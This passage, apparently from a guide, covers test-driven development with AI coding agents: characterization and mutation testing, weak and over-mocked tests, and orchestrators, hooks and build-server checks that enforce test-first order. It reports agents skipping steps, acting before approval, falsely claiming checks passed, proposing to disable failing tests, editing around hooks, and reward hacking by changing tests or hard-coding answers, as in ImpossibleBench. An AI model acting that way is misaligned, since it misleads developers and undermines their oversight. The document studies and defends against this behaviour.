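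The 94.3% figure is weak evidence of what a developer would gain by writing one test first. SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub issues and the code changes that resolved them, and its tests come from those changes. People who write a test alongside a fix know how the fix works, so the test can include function names, exact error messages and unusual cases that aren't in the issue. TDFlow received the source code of all these tests at once, along with their error messages and the older tests that had to keep passing. It then had up to ten rounds of attempts to pass the same tests that determined its score.

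In the discount example, the developer's first test said only that an order of 120 costs 108. An agent with the equivalent of the benchmark's tests would have started with five, including the one that checks that 100.01 becomes 90.01 after discounting and rounding. The developer didn't know about the rounding problem until a payment failed. More generally, Liang and colleagues argue that when a model receives tests in advance, it may do better because it has a fuller specification, not because the process is test-first.

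### Code that has no tests

With old code, there may be nobody who knows the correct output. Before an agent restructures such code, the team needs characterization tests, which record what the program does now. In *Characterization Testing*, Feathers describes a simple way to write them, which is to call the function, assert a dummy value, run the test, and copy the real output from the failure message into the test.

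Suppose the shop has an old function for the price of gift wrapping. The agent asserts that wrapping three items costs `None`, and the failure message shows that the function returned 7. The finished test is:

```python
def test_gift_wrap_for_3_items_currently_costs_7():
    assert gift_wrap_cost(items=3) == 7
```

The oracle here is the old program. Beck considers it a mistake in ordinary TDD to copy the program's output into a test, but characterization tests do this deliberately. If the shop's listed price is 2 per item, the 7 is probably a bug, and the test now preserves it. Feathers advises leaving such a test in place until someone has established that the behaviour is wrong. He once fixed a bug and received complaints from users who had depended on it. If the manager decides that the price should be 6, the developer can change the 7 in the test to 6, which gives the bug fix its failing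 test.

A finished characterization test passes on the existing code, so nobody has seen its final assertion fail. The article *empirical characterization testing* (2025) recommends temporarily breaking the code and watching each assertion fail, the same remedy as for the discount's boundary test. *Managing the Stochastic* (2025) includes characterization in a workflow for agents, where the tests must cover enough of the old code before anyone changes it, and all later changes must pass them. Code that is hard to test this way goes to a person for analysis.

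The main danger is that people will later mistake recorded behaviour for approved behaviour. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, studied 145 past changes to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three open-source Python projects. They inserted small faults that the projects' own tests missed, then asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write tests for the changed code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of these tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct version, while only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault.

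Part of this imbalance came from the method, because the model revised each test until it passed on the code it had been given. Existing tools work the same way and would have discarded the few tests that revealed a fault. Of the tests that enforced a fault, 83% to 91% still did so at the end of the project history that Charoosaei and colleagues followed. Anyone who fixes such a fault will see a test fail and have to work out whether the fix or the test is wrong.

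Including a word like "currently" in the test's name makes this easier, as does keeping characterization tests in a separate file. New behaviour in old code still needs an ordinary test, with an expected result that comes from a person or a specification.

### Weighing cost against risk

Having the coding agent write its own tests takes the least organisation. These tests can catch crashes and later regressions, and they are enough for a throwaway script whose output someone will look at anyway. Writing them still uses resources. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) compared runs in which four models were told either to write tests or not to. The instruction made no statistically significant difference to any model's success, but substantially changed resource use for three. The main risk is that the tests will confirm the agent's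 misreading of the task, and adding more tests from the same agent does little to reduce that risk.

A separate agent uses more computing. In Sion and April's study, it used about 67,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per service when it worked from the specification alone, and about 126,000 when it also read the code. It can also raise false alarms. Only 1.9% of the tests it wrote from the specification alone were wrong, but a rule that blocked release on any failure would have stopped a correct program in 6 of 15 runs. Somebody therefore has to settle disagreements between the two agents. A separate agent makes most sense for code that will last for years and has a detailed specification with many interacting rules. If the request is a single ambiguous sentence, both agents may misread it in the same way.

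Human-written tests take the most time. TDFlow cost $1.01 per issue with human-written tests and $4.12 when it wrote its own, but the first figure leaves out the human work of writing the tests. That work is worth doing where a mistake would be serious and the right answer is not written down anywhere, as is often true of prices, access permissions and data deletion.

But the person doesn't have to write the test code. In the strict workflow, the agent drafts each test and a person approves the expected answer, which takes much less time and still brings in knowledge the agent lacks. Approval only works if the person reads the test carefully, and *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) gives reason to doubt that people do. Writing down the expected answer before seeing the agent's is safer. For the discount, the person would write 108, 80 and 90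 next to three order totals. If the agent then proposes 118, its answer will conflict with one the person has already written.

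## Checking that a failing test fails for the right reason

After a developer decides that an order of 120 should cost 108 after a discount, the agent has to write a test that compares the program's answer with 108. A failing first run is evidence that the test does this only if the comparison caused the failure. Suppose the first run fails because the agent misspelled the function's name in the test. The agent then writes the discount code and corrects the spelling, and the test passes. A script that checks only for a failure followed by a pass will accept this test, even though the assertion never ran without the discount code.

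A good failure message includes both the program's result and the expected one. In the discount example it was `assert 120 == 108`, and the UT Austin slides give `expected calls == 1, observed 3` for a program that wrongly repeats a request. Such a message shows that the test distinguishes the current program from one that gives the expected result for this input. It doesn't show that the expected result is right, or that the test would detect other mistakes in the same code.

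### Useful and useless failures

The first message in this table is the useful kind. In the other four cases, something stopped the test before it could check the price. (A fixture is something the testing tool prepares before a test starts, such as a sample order.)

| Cause | Sample message | What the reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Missing behaviour | `assert 120 == 108` | Does the shop charge 120 now, and should it charge 108? |
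| Import error | `ImportError: attempted relative import with no known parent package` | Would this error remain after the agent adds the feature? |
| Missing fixture | `fixture 'sample_order' not found` | Did any line of the test run? |
| Typo | `NameError: name 'discounted_totl' is not defined` | Is the mistake in the test or in the program? |
| Broken environment | `error: unrecognized arguments: --no-header` | Do the older tests still run on this machine? |

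Only the first message would change if the test expected 118, so that is a quick way to tell them apart.

The labels that testing tools print are of limited help in checking why a test failed. pytest reports a missing fixture as an ERROR, but it reports anything that goes wrong inside the test function as FAILED, so a misspelt name gets the same label as a failed assertion. A script therefore has to look at the type of exception, and the simplest rule is to accept only an `AssertionError`.

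That rule is too strict for some bug reports, because the bug may itself be a crash. *Issue2Test* (Nashid, Pradel and colleagues, 2025) addresses this in a system that writes tests from bug reports. The system classifies each failure as a compilation error, a runtime error or an assertion failure, and separately asks a language model whether the reported bug caused it. In one example, the first test stopped because it defined a class outside any installed Django application. After a repair, the test reached its assertion and failed because Django displayed the wrong text, which was the reported bug.

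Useless failures used to be very common. *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) examined 994 tests that two tools had written with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, and 435 of them did not both fail before the project's real fix and pass after it. Environment errors accounted for 120 of these (including the unrecognised argument in the table), misuse of a software library for 101, and wrong assertions for 58. *Echo* (2026) also found that many unsuccessful tests could not run properly, and the import error in the table is one of its examples.

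Better models make fewer of these mechanical mistakes. With OpenHands, the more autonomous of the two tools Filippelli and colleagues studied, environment errors affected 41% of the tests from GPT-4o-mini and 7% of those from the newer GPT-5-mini. Misunderstood requirements stayed at about 2%. Both models are small and well behind current ones. A reviewer today will probably see fewer broken tests and a larger share of mistakes that only someone who understands the request can find.

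### Who should judge the failure

A script can recognise an assertion failure, but someone still has to decide whether the assertion checks the right behaviour. *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to judge, from the bug report and the test's output, whether a test had failed for the right reason. Of the 176 generated tests that GPT-4o accepted, 49 did not go from failing to passing when the real fix was applied. It also rejected 128 of 449 good tests written by the projects' own developers.

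The model's judgement was still useful for deciding which tests needed another repair. When Ahmed and colleagues used it this way, their system produced good tests for 167 of the 449 issues, compared with 132 when it made a single repair without that judgement. A current model would probably do better than GPT-4o. Even so, the agent should show the developer the actual failure message, because its claim that the test fails for the right reason may be wrong.

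Even an assertion failure that appears to match the bug report can come from a bad test. For three of the 11 issues from the documentation tool Sphinx, the tests that Nashid and colleagues generated failed at an assertion both before and after the real fix, so they rejected correct code. In at least one of these cases, the model had classified the failure as a direct match for the bug report. If an approved test keeps failing after a sensible attempt at the feature, the developer should recheck the test as well as the code.

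A developer who rejects a test should say exactly what is wrong with it. Filippelli and colleagues added a sentence of guidance to the bug report in 11 cases where a test had been bad, and seven of the new tests were good. Those seven included all three cases where the original assertion was wrong. Each added sentence specified what the test should have handled, such as all the file formats a function could return, so somebody had to diagnose the mistake first.

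### Tests that turn green and still check little

A test can fail, then pass, and still be almost worthless. A tautological test repeats the logic of the code it checks, so it passes even when the code is wrong. The crudest version compares a function with itself:

```python
def test_discount():
    assert discounted_total(120) == discounted_total(120)
```

This test fails with an import error until `discount.py` exists. After that, it passes no matter what price the function returns. Running it against the placeholder that charges the full price reveals the problem, because the test passes when it should fail.

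A subtler version gets past the placeholder:

```python
def test_order_of_120_gets_the_discount():
    assert discounted_total(120) == 120 * (1 - DISCOUNT_RATE)
```

If the agent has already set `DISCOUNT_RATE` to 0.10, this test compares 120 with 108 and fails, as it should. But if someone later sets the rate to 0.20 by mistake, both sides of the comparison change and the test still passes, whereas a test that expected the literal number 108 would fail.

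Writing the test first doesn't reliably prevent this. In *TDD inside the agent loop*, Böckeler told agents to practise TDD, but some wrote tests that got the "expected" answer by running the program's own code again. Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) found related problems in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, which examined 675 records of the agent Codex writing tests for existing projects. In 75 of them (11%), the agent kept tests with faulty expectations. Some tests preserved behaviour the agent had recognised as a bug, and in others the agent had weakened the assertions until they no longer checked what it intended.

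`assert discounted_total(120) < 120` is a typical weak assertion. It fails on the placeholder because the discount is missing and passes once the agent adds it, but it would also pass if the function returned 0. *Understanding Bug-Reproducing Tests* (2026) examined the 25 assertion commands that developers use most and classed 11 as potentially weak in tests that reproduce bugs, compared with 8 in tests generally. One likely reason is that bug reports often leave out the correct result, as with the shop's rounding bug. For that bug, `assert discounted_total(100.01) != 90.009` would reproduce the customer's complaint but accept almost any other price.

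A test with an exact assertion can also miss a fault because its input is too simple. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a command that has to accept several file paths. Claude Opus 5 tested it with two paths and GPT-5.6 Sol with one, so only Opus's test detected a faulty version that ignored the second path.

Some tests pass even without working code. Pasternak and colleagues replaced the body of every function in a project with a stub that did nothing useful, then reran the tests. Between 8% and 14% of the agents' tests still passed, depending on the agent, compared with 11% of the human-written ones. The agents had written these tests for finished code. In a test-first workflow, running the tests against a placeholder before anyone approved them would have exposed most of those that pass without working code.

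### Mocks that replace the thing under test

A mock is a stand-in for a real component. Tests of a checkout normally need one for the payment company, since nobody wants to charge a real card each time the suite runs. The following test has two mocks, and one of them is a mistake:

```python
def test_checkout_charges_the_discounted_total():
    payments = Mock()
    with patch("checkout.discounted_total", return_value=108):
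        checkout.pay(order_total=120, payments=payments)
    payments.charge.assert_called_once_with(108)
```

The `payments` mock reasonably records what the checkout tries to charge. The `patch` line replaces the discount function with a stand-in that always returns 108. The test can still fail for the right reason when the checkout ignores the discount, and it passes once the checkout calls the function. But if the agent later changes `discounted_total` to return whole cents and doesn't update the checkout, the real shop will charge 10,800 for the order while the test keeps passing, because the stand-in still returns 108. Deleting the `patch` line fixes the test by making it use the real discount function.

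When reviewing a test with mocks, the developer should check which real code still runs. In its TDD skill, Nous Research tells agents to use real code unless a mock is unavoidable, but its example of a bad test is unconvincing. The test gives a retry function a mock operation that fails twice and then succeeds. Nous Research criticises it for testing the mock, yet the retry function is real, and the test would fail if that function gave up after two attempts.

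Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, measured how often agents add mocks. They collected about 1.25 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories that contained configuration files for Claude Code, Copilot or Cursor. Agents had written or co-written 48,563 of the commits, and 11,035 of those changed tests. Of these test commits, 36% added mocks, compared with 26% of the test commits that had no sign of an agent. (The paper's abstract loosely gives these as percentages of all commits.)

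Part of the gap could come from agents working on different kinds of projects, so Hora and Robbes also compared commits within the same repositories. In the 179 repositories with at least 50 agent commits, the median share of test commits that added mocks was 36% for agents and 28% for non-agents. They class this as a small effect. In repositories with fewer agent commits, the difference was negligible.

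The study doesn't establish that agents use too many mocks. It counted any commit whose tests gained a new name containing a word such as "mock", "stub" or "fake", without judging whether the real component would have worked. Some commits in the comparison group may also contain unlabelled AI-written code. The result is still a good reason to check mocks during review and to write a policy for them. The browser-use project, for example, tells agents never to mock anything except the language model. Hora and Robbes found five agent commits there that added mocks, two of which seemed to break the rule.

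### Mutation testing on the discount function

A failing test before the change shows that the test notices when the whole feature is missing. Mutation testing checks whether the suite notices smaller mistakes, and it works as follows:

1. Start with code that passes all its tests.
2. Make one small change that should break it. The changed version is called a mutant.
3. Run the tests. If any test fails, the suite has detected the mutant.
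4. Undo the change and repeat with the next one.

The mutation score is the number of mutants detected divided by the number tried. The agent made one mutant by hand when it changed `>=` to `>` in the discount function.

The table shows four mutants of the function that takes 10 percent off orders of 100 or more. Each cell gives the price the mutant returns and whether the test at the top of its column passes or fails.

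| Mutant | 120 should cost 108 | 100 should cost 90 | 99 should cost 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "More than 100" in place of "100 or more" | 108, passes | 100, fails | 99, passes |
| Threshold of 101 | 108, passes | 100, fails | 99, passes |
| 20 percent discount | 96, fails | 80, fails | 99, passes |
| Discount always applied | 108, passes | 90, passes | 89.10, fails |

With only the first test, the suite detects one mutant in four, a score of 25%. Adding the test for 100 raises the score to 75%, and adding the test for 99 raises it to 100%.

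The shop's actual suite tested an order of 80 instead of 99 and would also detect all four mutants. But it would miss a mutant with a threshold of 90, which wrongly discounts an order of 95. The test for 99 detects that mutant but would miss one with a threshold of 99.50. A perfect score therefore depends on which mutants somebody thought to include.

Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, are impossible to detect because they don't change the program's behaviour. If every price in the shop were a whole number, for example, "more than 99" would mean the same as "100 or more". Equivalent mutants lower the score unfairly, and a person may have to look through the undetected mutants to find them.

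Mutation testing also takes the current code as correct, so a suite that enforces an agent's misreading of the request can still score 100%.

### How well agents' tests score

Agents do well when they write tests for existing code. Pasternak and colleagues removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects, asked three agents to replace them, and tested the results on up to 120 mutants per project. The average mutation score was 82% for Claude Code, 78% for Cursor and 72% for Codex, compared with 62.5% for the original human tests. The agents' lead shrank on larger projects, where Codex did about as well as the humans. Claude Code wrote an average of 299 tests per project, compared with 47 for Codex, so its higher score came with a lot more code to review.

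Egashira and colleagues set agents a task closer to test-first work, writing a test suite from a detailed specification without seeing any code. Across 165 applications, Claude Opus 5 detected 55.5% of the mutants and GPT-6 Astra 50.1%. About 95% of their tests were valid, meaning they passed on a correct program, but the suites were often too small and lacked the combinations of inputs needed to expose a fault. Equivalent mutants can't explain the low scores, because the benchmark includes only mutants that its own reference tests detect.

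The two studies tested some of the same models but got very different scores. Claude Opus 5 scored 82% in the first and 55.5% in the second, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind Codex, scored 72% and 37.7%. The lack of code may have contributed, but giving agents a working copy of the program to run didn't improve their scores. The difference in mutants probably matters more. Pasternak and colleagues used simple automatic edits, such as swapping a plus for a minus. Each mutant in TestSuiteBench broke a single requirement, and 73% of them caused only one reference test to fail. A team's mutation score is comparable with a published one only if the mutants are similar.

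For bug fixes, *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) introduced 1,962 mutants into code that agents had changed while resolving SWE-bench Verified issues. The agents' own tests detected 68.1% of them, and the benchmark's hidden tests detected 77.1%.

An undetected mutant is most useful when it prompts someone to check the requirements. If the tests still pass with the condition changed to "more than 100", someone should ask the manager whether an order of exactly 100 gets the discount. *Testuary* (2026) presents a system that instead reports surviving mutants to an agent, which improves the tests. The system discards any revision that fails or lowers the score. This saves work, but a person should still approve the expected value of 90, because the agent may have copied it from the current code's output.

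The main drawback is running time, because the tool may have to run the suite once for every mutant. The shop's 47 tests take 1.31 seconds, so 1,000 mutants would take about 22 minutes. That is too slow for every cycle but acceptable once per feature, especially if the tool changes only the lines that the agent has just written.

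## Making the agent keep to the order

A failing test run is useful only if the agent does it before writing the code. Agents often skip this step, even when told to follow TDD. Asked for a 10 percent discount, an agent may write `discount.py` and all four tests at once, run the suite, see it pass, and report that it worked test-first. The developer can then no longer approve the expected 108 before any code depends on it.

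### What agents do instead

Love (2026), in *TDD in an agentic world*, writes that agents often ignore a demand for TDD in a project's instruction file. When they do respond to it, they write the entire test file and the implementation together, then run the tests. *Where are the test driven agentic workflows anyway* (2026) reports much the same and adds that agents don't make sure a test fails for the expected reason. In *Dual-loop BDD is the new Red-green TDD* (2026), the same developer describes a milder departure from TDD. Claude Code, told to use red-green TDD, wrote most or all of the tests before any code, so it worked test-first but not in small steps.

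In *TDD inside the agent loop*, Böckeler had to revise her prompt before Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed TDD reasonably well, and no run followed it perfectly. The agent rarely refactored, so she put more emphasis on that phase. It then refactored more often, but it sometimes judged the design of a badly organised program to be good enough.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, measured how often agents skip the failing test. They gave an agent a four-step plan for fixing reported bugs: read the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and validate the change with tests. A program labelled each action in the logs with the step it belonged to. The study covered 21,120 runs with four models and several versions of the plan. Under the standard plan, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 all tended to skip the reproduction test, and only Devstral-small,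 a small model specialised in coding, consistently did the steps in order. GPT-5 mini skipped the test mainly on easy bugs, which is a defensible way to save effort but departs from the plan. All four models are well behind today's best, so current agents may skip the test less often.

Agents also proceed without required approval. In *AgentLens* (2026), at least 15 of 32 reviews of agents' work found that the agent had skipped or merged steps, made edits or run tests before approval, or failed to stop at a mandatory checkpoint. One agent jumped from step 2 to step 8. At least 10 of the reviews found problems with verification, such as an agent claiming that all checks had passed when some had failed. An agent's claim that it saw the test fail is therefore poor evidence that it did.

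### Why they depart from it

One explanation is the training data. Ivett Ördög, whom Böckeler quotes, points out that models have learned from completed functions and their descriptions, but from very few step-by-step examples of TDD. Version histories don't supply these examples either. Under a rule like Beck's, which allows a commit only when all tests pass, the failing run is never recorded, so even a project written with strict TDD looks as if each test and its code were written together.

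This is a theory, but some of Liu and colleagues' results fit it. When they removed the plan, each model reverted to its own routine. Devstral-small still mostly reproduced the bug before fixing it, while the two DeepSeek models largely went straight from reading the code to changing it. When told to write the test after the fix, Devstral-small kept writing it first. Habits from training can apparently override an instruction, whether it is to write the test before the fix or after it.

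Long sessions may also make agents depart from the order. The instruction comes at the start, and after many steps it is only a small part of a context filled with file contents, error messages and the agent's earlier reasoning. Liu and colleagues tested this by repeating the plan every five steps. DeepSeek-V3 then followed the plan more closely, the other models followed it about as well as before, and success rates improved across the models. Reminders are easy enough to add that they are worth trying, but forgetting doesn't seem to be the main cause.

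Agents write too much code simply because they usually receive the whole request at once. Böckeler notes that giving an agent one requirement at a time would prevent this but would be very inefficient.

Love doubts that a team should force agents to follow TDD, and calls it "performative". TDD slows programmers down so that they think about design, and an agent doesn't experience that friction. This is a good argument against imposing every ritual of TDD, but a weaker one against requiring a failing test run and human approval, because those give a person evidence and control even if they don't help the agent. Love also wants separate phases with explicit transitions, so the disagreement is mostly about which steps to enforce.

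### Instructions and skills

Written instructions are the weakest control, because nothing forces the model to follow them. They can be a phrase in the prompt (such as Willison's "Use red/green TDD"), a rule in a file that the agent loads at the start of every session, or a more detailed skill.

Skills with the same label also differ in content. Liang and colleagues found that Vincent's skill and one by Addy Osmani include refactoring in the cycle, while one by Matt Pocock leaves it to a separate review. Swett guesses that a skill saying only "Follow Kent Beck's Canon TDD" would get a developer about 60% of the way. The guide to writing skills in Vincent's Superpowers collection recommends testing a skill by watching what the agent does without it, then writing it and checking whether the behaviour changes. Böckeler expects TDD prompts to need repeated testing, because each new model may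 respond to them differently.

Liang and colleagues separate the presence of a skill from its use, from the agent's adherence to it and from any benefit. A team can turn this into four checks, which apply equally to a rule in an instruction file:

| Question | How to find out |
|---|---|
| Does the instruction exist? | Look in the version of the project that the agent worked on |
| Does the agent load it? | Look for it in the session log |
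| Does the agent obey it? | Check that the log has a relevant failing run before the first edit to the source code |
| Is the result better? | Compare similar tasks done with and without the instruction |

A rule has no effect if it is saved under a file name that the agent doesn't look for. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) saved their instruction files as `AGENTS.md` for Codex and Qwen Code, but as `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code. Rules saved as skills can also be missed, because the agent may not recognise that the task calls for one.

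It is harder to check whether agents follow their instructions. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) examined 6,541 commits by agents in 268 repositories with instruction files. For each instruction, a model wrote a script to test whether a commit complied. Agents complied more often than not, but the instructions were sharply split between those they followed consistently and those they essentially never followed. Faulty scripts may explain some of the apparent noncompliance, since a script could qualify after passing only two of ten sample cases if another script largely agreed with it.

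The study also covered only instructions, such as a rule about naming functions, that someone can check in the committed files. "Run the test and watch it fail" can't be checked that way, because the finished commit looks the same whether or not the agent did it. To check this rule, a team needs the session log or a program that runs the tests itself.

Agents may follow an instruction without producing better results. Gloaguen and colleagues tested four combinations of agent and model on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and 138 new tasks from 12 less popular projects. The agents worked with no instruction file, with a model-generated file, and, on the new tasks, with a file written by the project's developers. With either kind of file, the agents ran more tests and searched and read more of the project. They also followed specific advice about tools. For example, they used the package manager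 `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't.

The files made no statistically significant difference to the share of tasks solved. Generated files lowered it by 0.5% on SWE-bench Lite and 2% on the new tasks, while the developers' own files raised it by 2.4%. Generated files increased the cost by 20% and 23% on the two sets of tasks, and the developers' files increased it by up to 19%.

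With 138 tasks, the study could easily have missed a small benefit from the developers' files. These files also covered much more than testing, so the result doesn't show whether TDD instructions help. The few measurements of TDD skills gave conflicting results. The study does show that frequent test runs in an agent's log don't prove that its code is better.

### Separate agents for tests and code

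A stronger method takes the choice of order away from the model. An ordinary program, called an orchestrator, starts one agent that may edit only test files. The orchestrator runs the new test itself, and if the test fails, it starts a second agent that may edit only source files. *Autonomous harness taming AI agents with TDD* describes a system similar to this. Claude Opus handles the first phase and Claude Sonnet writes the implementation. The orchestrator checks that the test fails before Sonnet starts and passes after it finishes.

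In the discount example, a test-writing agent that can edit only test files can't create the placeholder in `discount.py`, so its test stops at an import error. The orchestrator has to create the placeholder itself or make an exception that lets the agent add an empty function to a named file. If the orchestrator accepts any failure, it will count the import error as a red phase.

Hasanli, Kotilainen and colleagues (2026), in *TDD Governance for Multi-Agent Code Generation via Prompt Engineering*, go further and give the models no permission to write files at all. They began by collecting rules from books by Kent Beck and Robert Martin, choosing those that people tend to drop under deadline pressure. They stored the rules in a structured file, with each rule's original purpose, an interpretation for AI, and the constraints that follow from it. The system uses this file to write its prompts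 and to decide what to check. It works as follows:

1. A planning model divides the specification into steps, each with an expected test result (fail, then pass).
2. A model proposes a test. Its instructions limit it to test files.
3. The orchestrator checks the proposal's format, the folders it would change, and whether it suits the current phase. A person can also approve it here.
4. The orchestrator writes the files and runs the tests. It allows no implementation until a test has failed.
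5. A model proposes the smallest change that should pass the test, and the orchestrator checks, applies and tests that too.
6. If the test still fails, a model gets up to three attempts at a repair. The orchestrator stops sooner if the same failure repeats or a repair doesn't really change the code.
7. During refactoring, the orchestrator undoes any change that makes a test fail.

This is a sensible design, especially because the program that determines whether a phase is over is also the only one that can change the files. But the paper contains no figures on compliance, defects or cost. Hasanli and colleagues say that initial experiments suggest fewer unstable cycles of retries than with ordinary prompting, but they call their validation preliminary. They acknowledge that the system enforces most of the rules from the books through prompts, with only partial checks while it runs. The model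 is actually blocked from writing files, but a rule such as "write meaningful assertions" still works only if the model follows it.

### Hooks that block an edit

A team can get some of this control without a new orchestrator by using a hook, a script that runs automatically when an agent tries an action. If the agent tries to edit `discount.py`, its software first passes the details to the script, which can refuse the action and give a reason, such as "no failing test on record". According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the software then blocks the action and shows the model the reason, so the agent can go back and write the test. If the script returns no decision, the normal permission rules apply.

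How well a hook enforces the order depends on what it checks. The Prompt Shelf publishes one that blocks an edit if the source file has no corresponding test file. This would stop the agent from creating `discount.py` before `test_discount.py`. Once both files exist, the agent could add any amount of untested code, because the hook doesn't check whether a test has failed.

TDD Guard, an open-source tool for Claude Code, is stricter: it blocks both implementation without a failing test and code that goes beyond what the current test requires. A simple script can't check for the second problem, so the tool uses another language model. TDD Guard gets test results through a small add-on for each testing tool. Its developer, who comments online as Nizoss, later built Probity, which doesn't need these add-ons. Probity sends the pending action and recent session history to a second model, which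 allows or blocks the action. Probity works with Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot. According to documentation published under its earlier name, Conduct, a project turns on the rule by adding `enforceTdd()` to the settings for chosen folders.

Nizoss writes that the second model sometimes catches things a person would have missed, and that Codex had the most trouble following the basic TDD instructions. These are the impressions of the person who made the tools. Liang and colleagues also treat Probity's documentation as a description of a design that has not been independently shown to work.

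A hook can fail because the judging model refuses a legitimate step or accepts a bad one. The agent may also change a file in a way the hook doesn't check. TDD Guard's list of planned work includes checking changes made through shell commands, so an agent that rewrites `discount.py` from the command line may avoid the check. It may do this without trying to cheat, since Gloaguen and colleagues list the shell command `sed` as Codex's equivalent of Claude Code's editing tool. The hook also usually runs on the developer's computer with the developer's permissions, and an agent with the same permissions may be able to change the hook's settings.

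In tdd-cli, a small open-source project, the agent can't declare a phase finished. It has to run `tdd advance`, which runs the tests and works out the phase from the results. If a new test passes immediately, the tool won't close the cycle until the agent has proved that the test can fail, as it did for the discount's boundary test. The tool also makes the commits, putting tests and agreed placeholders in one and the implementation in another. This exposes any other code the agent wrote too early.

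The tool records such code but doesn't block it. According to its documentation, strict rules produce false refusals and "a blocked agent improvises around them". That is a reasonable objection to blocking an edit because a model flags it as slightly too much code. The objection is less convincing when no test has failed, and a team could block edits in that case and record the doubtful ones. By default, tdd-cli keeps its record in the user's home directory, outside the project. An agent working under the same user account might still be able to alter the record, so it is safer under a separate account.

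### A check on the build server

Some teams add a check at commit time. *Claude Code* (2025), an article about letting that agent make commits, lists excuses the agent gave for committing with failing tests. In one case it called the tests non-critical, and in another it proposed disabling them temporarily. The article's remedy is a Git hook that runs the tests and blocks the commit if any fail. The hook protects working code, but it doesn't check that a new test ever failed, and Git has an option to skip it.

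A build server is harder to avoid. It is a separate machine that tests each proposed change before anyone can merge it into the main version of a project. The agent has no control over it if the team also keeps the server's instructions out of the agent's reach. The server can reconstruct the failing run from the finished change:

1. Take the old code, as it was before the change.
2. Add only the new and edited tests.
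3. Run those tests, and reject the change unless each one fails at an assertion.
4. Add the new code.
5. Run the same tests, and reject the change unless they all pass.
6. Run the whole suite, and reject the change if anything fails.

A change that only tidies the code has no new tests, so the server goes straight to the last step. If the bug is itself a crash, step 3 has to accept the crash.

Gloaguen and colleagues used much the same check when they built their benchmark. They kept a generated test only if it failed on the old code and passed with the real developers' change. Then they read the tests and corrected those that were too closely tied to the original solution. The automatic check can't detect that problem, because such a test also fails on the old code and passes with the developers' change.

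The procedure needs adjusting for the discount example. The old code has no `discount.py`, so step 3 would give an import error unless the server adds the placeholder that returns the full price. With the placeholder, the tests for orders of 120 and 100 fail, as they should, but the test that expects an order of 80 to cost 80 passes because the placeholder already returns 80. That test failed during development only because the agent's first version discounted every order.

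The server would therefore reject a good test. The team could run the check after each small step instead of once for the whole feature, but that takes more computing and requires a saved version for every step. It would be simpler to make an exception for a test that passes on the old code but fails on a deliberately broken version of the new code. In this case, the agent's first version would work as the broken one.

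The reconstruction proves that the tests can fail without the new code, but not that the agent wrote them first. An agent that wrote the discount function and then added good tests would pass every step. The order still matters, because models in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment detected fewer faults when they saw the faulty code before writing the tests. The server also runs too late to give the developer an early look at the expected price. A team that wants both protections can use a hook or separate agents to control the order, and save a copy of each test when the developer approves it. The server can then reject the change if the final test differs from the approved copy.

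## When the agent passes the tests without doing the work

An agent can write its tests first, show that they fail, wait for approval, and still finish with a passing suite and no proper feature. Suppose the developer has approved three discount tests, which expect orders of 120, 100 and 80 to cost 108, 90 and 80. The agent could pass them without doing what the developer wanted in any of these ways:

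- It could change the tests, for instance by editing the expected 108 to 120 so that the full price passes.
- It could write code that fits only the tested inputs, such as a function that contains the three answers and no calculation.
- It could pass the tests honestly but deliver something other than what the developer asked for. For example, it might write a correct `discounted_total` and then give the checkout its own copy of the calculation. If the shop later raises the discount in `discounted_total`, customers will keep paying the old price.

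Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets a good score without doing the work the score is meant to measure. In programming, its clearest forms are changing the tests and writing code that works only for the tested inputs. Accidental bugs in behaviour that no test covers are a separate problem.

### What agents do when a test is wrong

A passing test suite doesn't show how the agent got it to pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) solves this problem by giving agents tests that they can't pass by doing the task as written. It uses 349 tasks from SWE-bench and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. A model altered the tests to contradict the written task. The "one-off" version makes one expected value wrong, while the "conflicting" version keeps the correct assertion and adds a second one that contradicts it.

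The researchers instructed agents to follow the written task, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any pass therefore violated the instructions. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers also discarded altered tests that passed with the project's real fix or with no change to the code.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. It passed 54% of the conflicting ones, and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%. Violations were much rarer on the contest problems, where the agent wrote a single function and had no tools for editing files. GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off tasks there.

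These rates are a poor guide to everyday work, where an agent can usually pass the tests honestly. For example, only seven of the 800 TDFlow runs involved gaming. The impossible tasks are closer to what happens after a developer approves a wrong test. If the request says 10 percent off the whole order and the approved test expects an order of 120 to cost 118, the agent can't satisfy both and should say so.

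The wording of the prompt made a large difference on the contest problems. With the conflicting tests, a stricter prompt reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%, and the rate for o3, an older OpenAI model, from over 85% to 33%. The loosest prompt told the agent to follow the specification, pass all the tests and not modify them. When "pass all the tests" was left out, both models still passed more than 85% of the tasks. The strictest prompt told the agent to look for tests that contradict the specification, to stop and explain if it found one, and not to change the code to fit such a test.

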